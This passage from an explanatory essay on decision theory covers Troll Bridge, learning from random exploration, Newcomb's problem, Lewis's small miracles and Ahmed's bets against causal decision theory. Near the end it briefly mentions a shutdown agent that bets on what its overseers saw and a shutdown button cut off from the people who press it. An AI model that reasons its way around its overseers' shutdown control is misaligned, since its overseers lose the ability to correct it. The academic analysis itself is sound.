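5. So if the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10.

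By Löb's theorem, any system that can prove "if statement S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The agent can carry out the five steps itself, so it proves that crossing yields −10 and never crosses by choice.

The agent would stay put and forgo 10 even if an explosion lowered its utility by only a millionth of a unit, because it isn't weighing a risk. Demski also describes an agent whose beliefs improve gradually as it finds new proofs. It may cross successfully for a long time, then find this argument and stop.

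An agent that only counts results can fail in a simpler way. Suppose that it explores 2% of the time and then tosses a coin between crossing and staying. Deliberately crossing the rest of the time would earn 9.7 per round, and deliberately staying would earn −0.1. What the agent learns depends on which crossings it counts:

| The agent's habit | Average over all its crossings | Average over random crossings |
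|---|---|---|
| usually crosses | 9.8 | −10 |
| usually stays | −10 | −10 |

An agent that counts all its crossings keeps crossing if it started out optimistic, while one that counts only its random trials never chooses to cross, whatever it believed at first. In the chief executive example, only the random decisions gave the right answer, but here they give the wrong answer because the troll can tell random crossings from deliberate ones.

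### Whether the troll is fair

*Musings on Exploration* objects that the troll in Troll Bridge punishes random exploration, which is what makes causal learning possible. Nobody would reject randomised medical trials because an imaginary demon might poison every patient in the trial. The post also shows that a troll can punish other ways of exploring. For example, if an agent experiments whenever the information is valuable enough, a troll can blow up the bridge whenever the agent does so.

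Demski agrees that such a troll is unfair to an agent that only counts results. Whether that agent fails depends on its initial beliefs, and it has good evidence that crossing is dangerous. The agent that reasons logically refuses to cross whatever its initial beliefs, and its only reason is an argument about itself. Demski compares it to a chess player who sees a winning queen sacrifice but doesn't make it, because the player thinks only bad players sacrifice their queens and so expects to play badly afterward.

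Several commenters defended the agent, arguing that if it acts only on proof, it can't be sure its own axioms are consistent, so it may be right to avoid a bridge whose safety depends on them. Demski accepted much of this for agents that need proofs, but not for agents that use probabilities, which should be able to conclude that the risk is small and the reward is large. This reply is convincing, since the agent refuses to cross even when the possible loss is trivial.

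In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski considered avoiding this problem by letting the agent judge actions by separate counterfactual estimates instead of by conditioning. The agent could then still expect 10 from crossing even if it had proved that crossing was bad. Because it might therefore cross by choice, the third step of the argument would fail, and the proof with it. But Demski argued that an agent whose counterfactual estimates differ from its conditional ones will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Demski therefore proposed an agent whose two kinds of estimate come to agree in real situations without being the same by definition. On the real bridge, both would be 10. Demski had not worked out how to build such an agent, and suggested replacing forced exploration with experiments chosen for the value of their information.

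### When a random decision predicts a deliberate one

A random trial predicts the effect of a deliberate decision only if the decision has the same average effect when made at random as when made deliberately. This condition can fail even when nobody reacts to the randomness. Suppose dismissing the chief executive adds 15 in bad times and loses 5 in good times, and the two are equally common. Random dismissals then add 5 on average. But if the board makes 90% of its deliberate dismissals in bad times, those add 0.9 · 15 − 0.1 · 5 = 13 on average, so the random trials underestimate their effect. To correct this, the board could compare the random decisions separately for good and bad times, or randomly cancel some of the dismissals it was about to make, as Hanson suggests.

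The other difficulty is that people may respond to how a decision was made. Suppose again that dismissal by itself adds 5 to the firm's value, but suppliers who hear of a dismissal suspect trouble and tighten their credit, which lowers the value by 8. If the board announces that it tossed a coin, the suppliers have no reason to worry, so the firm gains 5 in the random trials but loses 3 from a deliberate dismissal. The board can avoid this error by keeping the coin toss secret until the firm's value is known, so that suppliers react to every dismissal the same way. Secrecy would not have helped with Taylor's stuck button, because people discover that for themselves.

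Learning from random trials also doesn't help against someone who predicts the agent's deliberate choices. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* mentions a game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who can predict those choices but not the output of a separate random device. If the agent usually plays rock, the opponent plays paper, so in random trials scissors wins every time. But once the agent switches to scissors on purpose, the opponent switches to rock. The move that does best in the trials is always one that would lose if the agent chose it deliberately. The agent can do better by treating "let the device pick one of the three" as a fourth option. It then breaks even on average, because the opponent can predict that the agent will use the device but not which move the device will pick.

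## Small miracles in philosophical theories of causal choice

An opponent who can predict an agent's choices also appears in Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle in decision theory. The agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a very reliable predictor judged yesterday that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it judged that the agent would take both. Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or both because they disagree about what an agent should suppose when it considers an act.

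### Two ways of supposing an act

The two main theories both weight the value V of each outcome o by a probability that depends on the act a:

```
evidential decision theory:   Σ P(o | a)    · V(o)     summed over the outcomes o
causal decision theory:       Σ P(a □→ o)   · V(o)
```

Here a □→ o stands for "if the agent did a, o would follow". Evidential decision theory conditions on the act, as if the agent had just learned that it would perform the act. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, illustrates the difference with a Rolex. Owning one is evidence that you are rich, but buying one makes you poorer. Pearl's do(a) is one way to make the causal supposition precise.

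If the agent is certain that it cannot affect some state of the world s, the causal theory uses the same probability of s for every action, and its formula becomes Σ P(s) · V(a, s). In Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability that the million is in the box. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so the causal theory recommends taking both. This is a dominance argument, because taking both is better in every state that the agent cannot affect. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the evidential theory values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000, so it recommends taking one.

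### A miracle just before the act

The causal formula requires an account of what would happen if the agent did something it is not going to do. This is hard to give if the laws of nature are deterministic. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, calls laws deterministic if any two worlds that obey them perfectly are either exactly alike at all times or never exactly alike. If someone in such a world had acted differently, either something would have broken the laws or the entire past would have been different.

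Lewis held that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some world with both A and C is more similar to ours than any world with A but not C. The philosopher Kit Fine objected with an example about President Nixon and a button that launches nuclear missiles. If Nixon had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where the signal fades in the wire and nothing much happens seems more similar to ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied by comparing four kinds of world in which Nixon presses the button:

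| What happens | Exact match with our world | Violations of our laws |
|---|---|---|
| A few extra neurons fire, Nixon presses, the missiles fly | until just before the press | one small |
| Nixon presses and nothing violates the laws | never | none |
| The neurons fire, Nixon presses, the signal vanishes | until just before the press | two small |
| The neurons fire, Nixon presses, then every trace of the press vanishes | always, except for a short interval | one small, one enormous |

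The first kind has to count as the closest if the sentence about Nixon is to be true. Lewis therefore ranked the considerations in this order:

1. Avoid large, widespread and varied violations of the laws.
2. Make the region of exact match as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in things that people care about.

The extra neurons are the "small miracle". The miracle violates the laws of our world, but not the slightly different laws of the world where it happens. It comes shortly before the act because the change needs time to take effect. If a match is lying a foot from the box, nobody can strike it at that moment without moving it a foot instantly.

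A small miracle can make two worlds diverge, but making them converge again takes a large one. In Lewis's example, where Nixon presses the nuclear button, the second miracle would have to remove his fingerprint, his memories, the click on the tape and the light that has already left through the window. Lewis used this asymmetry to explain why the future depends on what people do now and the past does not. Adam Elga argued in 2000 that Lewis's ranking of worlds by similarity doesn't guarantee this result. McNamara writes in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that causal decision theorists still almost always use Lewis's account.

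In 1981 Lewis used the same account to defend the view that people in a deterministic world could have acted otherwise. On his view, someone who kept a hand down was able to raise it. If they had raised it, some event would have violated a law shortly beforehand, but raising the hand would neither have violated a law nor caused a violation. The person therefore didn't need the power to break a law, which they would need to raise the hand faster than light. Critics have asked what guarantees that the violation comes before the act and is not part of it.

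On this account, a causal decision theorist who believes in determinism evaluates every act they will not perform by considering a world in which a small miracle occurs. This is harmless in Newcomb's problem, because the miracle does not change yesterday's prediction or the contents of the box.

### A bet on the past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a bet for which the miracle does matter. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie believes in determinism and also believes that she is free to choose. She has to accept one of two bets on a proposition P, which says that the past determined her to take Bet 2:

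| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

To make P precise, Ahmed has Suzie raise her hand for Bet 1 and lower it for Bet 2. P is then the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she lowers her hand now.

Nothing Suzie does can affect the state of the world at that time. If P has probability p, the causal theory therefore calculates

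```
Bet 1:   10p − 1 · (1 − p)  = 11p − 1
Bet 2:   1p − 10 · (1 − p)  = 11p − 10
```

Bet 1 is $9 better whatever p is, so it dominates Bet 2. But Suzie knows that if she takes Bet 1, the past determined her to take Bet 1, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. So the causal theory recommends a certain loss over a certain gain, and a bookmaker could repeat the offer indefinitely.

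The $10 in the calculation is what Suzie wins in a world where a small miracle occurs. Suppose P is true, so that Suzie will lower her hand. The nearest world where she raises it has the same distant past, so P is true there too. In that world a few neurons misfire, in violation of our laws, and her hand goes up. The causal theory gives this possibility a weight of p, although Suzie is certain that nothing will break the laws. Ahmed points out that Bet 1 is equivalent to a bet that wins $10 if something breaks the laws and loses $1 if nothing does.

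He compares the mistake to ignoring relevant evidence about a tennis match. An oracle says Federer will win 95% of his future matches against Nadal, but Nadal will win every one played on clay. If the next match is on clay, it would be foolish to bet on Federer. Similarly, the causal theory bases the value of each bet on how it does across a range of nearby worlds, even though Suzie knows how it does in the actual one.

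A defender of the causal theory might say that Newcomb's problem already showed this, since an agent who takes both boxes from an infallible predictor also ends up poorer. Ahmed replies that many thoughtful people accept that result, whereas everyone he asked about his own bets, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. Suzie also needs to believe only in determinism, not in a fantastic predictor.

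Giving up determinism doesn't help much. Suppose the laws make some past condition Q 20% likely if Suzie takes Bet 1 and 80% likely if she takes Bet 2. Bet 1 now wins $3 if Q holds and loses $1 otherwise, while Bet 2 wins $1 if Q holds and loses $3 otherwise. Bet 1 is $2 better either way, so the causal theory recommends it. But people who take Bet 1 lose 20 cents on average, and people who take Bet 2 gain 20 cents.

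### A bet on the laws

In Ahmed's other case, the agent bets on the laws themselves. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren, 2021) gives a version in which a scientist is finishing a paper on a deterministic system of laws, L, and is almost certain that L is true. The scientist can either endorse or deny L in the conclusion, and cares only about being right. Endorsing L is obviously the better choice.

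The causal theory, combined with Lewis's miracles, gives a different answer. Suppose the scientist gives L a probability of 0.99 and expects to endorse it with probability q, whether or not L is true. Suppose also that if L is false, it would be false whatever the scientist wrote.

| | Probability | Endorsing would be right | Denying would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true, and the scientist will endorse it | 0.99q | yes | yes |
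| L is true, and the scientist will deny it | 0.99(1 − q) | no | no |
| L is false | 0.01 | no | yes |

In the first row, the scientist is going to endorse L, so a denial would have required a miracle, which would have made L false and the denial correct. The second row follows from the same reasoning in reverse. Endorsing L is worth 0.99q and denying it is worth 0.99q + 0.01, so the causal theory recommends denial however confident the scientist is.

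An example from the philosopher Cian Dorr, which McNamara repeats, suggests that the trouble lies in Lewis's account of what would have happened. Frank has spent his career defending a deterministic law that is in fact true. Lewis's account implies that if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, Frank's whole career would have been devoted to a mistake. This is plainly false, and the example has nothing to do with decisions.

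### Elga's dilemma

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no account of supposition gets both kinds of case right within a theory that values each act by an average over the worlds where the agent performs it. The proof covers evidential decision theory and most causal theories, however they weight the worlds.

Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold, and suppose the agent thinks D is more likely than not. In Elga's first problem, the agent endorses D by raising a hand and denies it by leaving the hand down, and cares only about being right. In the second, let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900 was such that, if D holds, the agent raises the hand. The agent receives a large prize M if H is true and a small prize T for leaving the hand down. This second problem has the same structure as Newcomb's, with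 H corresponding to the presence of the million dollars.

A causal decision theorist would like to endorse D in the first problem and collect the small prize in the second. Elga writes the probabilities under each supposition as follows:

| Supposing the agent | D and H | H but not D | D but not H | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raises the hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| leaves it down | 0 | d | e | f |

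The zeros are there because D and H together would make the hand go up, while D without H would keep it down. The two choices then require

```
first problem:    a > d + f
second problem:   a + b ≤ d      (for the small prize to win however small it is)
```

But the second line makes a no larger than d, which contradicts the first.

If an agent stays 0.99 confident in D whichever choice it supposes it makes, it must consider H at least 0.99 likely when supposing that it raises its hand, and at most 0.01 likely when supposing that it leaves its hand down. So it cannot treat both the laws and the past as independent of its choice. Elga, a causal decision theorist, finds each of the three assumptions attractive and doesn't say which to give up.

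Fusco answers that an agent's probabilities can change as it deliberates. In one example, a predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she foresaw that the agent would stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she foresaw that it would go there. An agent that thinks the trip 25% likely values it at 0.25 · $15 = $3.75 and values staying at 0.75 · $10 = $7.50. But if it boards the bus anyway and becomes nearly certain that it will arrive, it values the trip at almost $15 and staying at almost nothing.

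An agent that starts with the same probabilities in two problems can therefore end with different ones if the prizes differ. In Elga's first problem, the agent becomes confident that it will raise its hand, and therefore that H is true. In the second, it becomes confident that it won't, and therefore that H is false. Elga's proof rules out the desired pair of choices only for an agent that uses the same probabilities in both problems.

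The proof does have this gap, but Lewis's miracles don't fill it. If the agent holds the past fixed, H is equally likely under both suppositions, so a + b = d. Then a cannot exceed d + f, and endorsing D is never the better choice, whatever the agent expects to do. The same is true in the scientist's table, where denial is ahead by 0.01 for every value of q. The agent would have to hold the laws fixed in the first problem and the past fixed in the second, and its changing probabilities give it no reason to do so. Fusco deliberately leaves open whether the past or the laws would have been different. Deliberation doesn't help Suzie either, because Bet 1 stays $9 ahead even when she is certain she will take it and lose.

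### Theories that respect the laws

Williamson and Sandgren want the causal theory to treat "L is true" and "L is false" as states that the scientist cannot affect. Endorsing L would then be worth 0.99 and denying it 0.01. They offer two ways to justify this. The first is to read the bet as about the actual world's laws, so a hypothetical world's laws make no difference. The second is to admit impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws determine that the scientist endorses L but the scientist denies it anyway. Such worlds contain a contradiction, but some contradictory worlds are more like ours than others. A world where the philosopher Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle is otherwise much like ours, unlike a world where everything is true.

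Holding both the past and the laws fixed doesn't help Suzie, though. In the impossible world where P is true and she raises her hand, she still wins $10, so Bet 1 still dominates. Williamson and Sandgren therefore need a further rule for her case. As Elga describes it, the rule excludes any combination of act and state that is impossible under the laws. That removes the $10 gain and the $10 loss from her table, leaving Bet 1 with a $1 loss and Bet 2 with a $1 gain.

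Boris Kment's *Decision, causality, and predetermination* reaches the same result with a single principle, which is that an agent should evaluate an option by assuming it is compatible with all the facts that the decision doesn't affect. To evaluate Bet 1, Suzie assumes that the past and the laws allow her to take it, so P is false and she loses $1. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, the contents of the box are compatible with either choice, so the agent still takes both boxes.

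Others change the account of what would have happened. In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) gives a theory on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions of the universe would have been different if the agent had chosen differently. *Decision-making under determinism*, by Wolfgang Schwarz, suggests not evaluating options by the worlds where the agent chooses them. In an older framework by the statistician Leonard Savage, the agent lists states and asks what outcome each act would have in each state. If those states include both P and the laws, the scientist gets the right answer, but Suzie still takes Bet 1.

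Dorr holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary in microscopic detail. If Suzie had chosen differently, the state of the world in 10 million BC would have been slightly different, and P would have had a different truth value. *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, also by Schwarz, notes that a theory built on this account gives the recommendations Ahmed prefers. Ahmed objects that the past's dependence on the present is not causal. An agent who follows the theory also has to give up the small prize in Elga's second problem.

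McNamara argues that what would have happened depends on the question at issue. For the scientist, the question is whether L is true, so its answer stays fixed and the scientist endorses L. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in the opaque box, so the agent takes both boxes. Suzie's bets raise two questions, one about the past and one about the laws, and she cannot hold both answers fixed. McNamara concludes that no one world counts as the nearest in which she chooses differently. Given some technical assumptions, P(a □→ o) then equals P(o | a), so the causal theory agrees with the evidential theory and Suzie takes Bet 2.

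This gives intuitive answers in all three cases. Its weak point is deciding which questions a choice raises. Elga warned that any such approach would have trouble with a choice that combined a bet on the laws with a Newcomb problem. McNamara's agent may also choose differently depending on whether the laws come to its attention.

The philosopher James Joyce, whose view Fusco discusses, responds that Suzie has no real decision to make if determinism is true, because one of her options is then impossible, although she doesn't know which. She should therefore apply the causal theory only to the possibility that determinism is false. But then people who are certain of determinism can't use the theory, even though they still have to choose.

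Evidential decision theory handles these cases without modification. Conditional on Bet 1, Suzie loses $1, and conditional on Bet 2, she wins $1. Evidential decision theorists also endorse the laws they believe in. For Ahmed, Suzie is choosing between two histories that were always separate, one where P was true all along and one where it was false, rather than between two futures that branch from a shared past. But evidential decision theorists take one box in Newcomb's problem, and so leave behind $1,000 that they could certainly have had. How much Ahmed's cases should count against the causal theory depends on whether one finds that harder to accept than the more complicated causal theories. Either way, the cases show that Lewis's miracles, without some further restriction, are a poor guide to choice for anyone who believes in determinism.

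### Miracles and rare events

The small miracle separates an act from its causes and leaves the earlier past alone, much as the rare event X separates a shutdown button from the people who would normally press it. A physical version of Suzie's problem shows how close the two are. Suppose that the past settles which bet she takes unless a chance event X in her brain frees the choice. X has a probability of one in a million and is independent of everything before it. P now says that the past would lead her to take Bet 2 if X did not happen, and both P and each bet have a probability of ½. Compare three agents in her position:

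| | Probability of P if the agent takes Bet 1 | Bet 1 | Bet 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential theory | 0.0000005 | about −1 | about 1 |
| Causal theory | 0.5 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| Receives its winnings as utility only if X happens | 0.5 | 4.5 | −4.5 |

The causal agent and the agent that cares only about X have the same effective world model here. Both take Bet 1 and lose $1 in almost every case. Taylor's shutdown agent makes a similar mistake when it bets on what its overseers saw.

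But X can happen, while Suzie is certain that a miracle will not. If an agent's utility were constant in every world without an actual miracle, every act would have the same expected utility, because miracles have probability zero. The causal theory avoids this by evaluating each act at the nearest world where the agent performs it, and giving that world full weight even if the agent is certain that it isn't actual.

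The two agents also respond differently to a direct bet. Suppose someone offers Suzie a bet that wins her $10 if something breaks the laws and loses her $1 if nothing does. Let q be the probability that she accepts. If she is going to accept, she will lose $1. If she is going to refuse, the nearest world where she accepts contains a miracle, so she would win $10. The causal theory therefore values accepting at 10(1 − q) − q = 10 − 11q, which is high while she expects to refuse but falls to −1 as she becomes certain that she will accept. An agent that cares only about X would still want to bet on X when certain that it will accept, and would stake everything it owns.

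Suzie also couldn't learn the causal theory's answer from random trials, as a board can when it tosses a coin to decide whether to dismiss its chief executive. In a deterministic world, the past also determines how the coin lands, so every time Suzie raised her hand because of a toss, P would be false and she would lose $1. But in the version with a physical X, Bet 1 would win $10 in half of the trials in which X happened.

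Finally, Suzie wants the money, so Bet 1 is a bad choice by her own standards, and Ahmed can call it irrational for that reason. For the agent that cares only about X, however, Bet 1 is the right choice. Whoever owns the dollar can prevent the loss by giving the agent a different goal, without settling which decision theory is correct.
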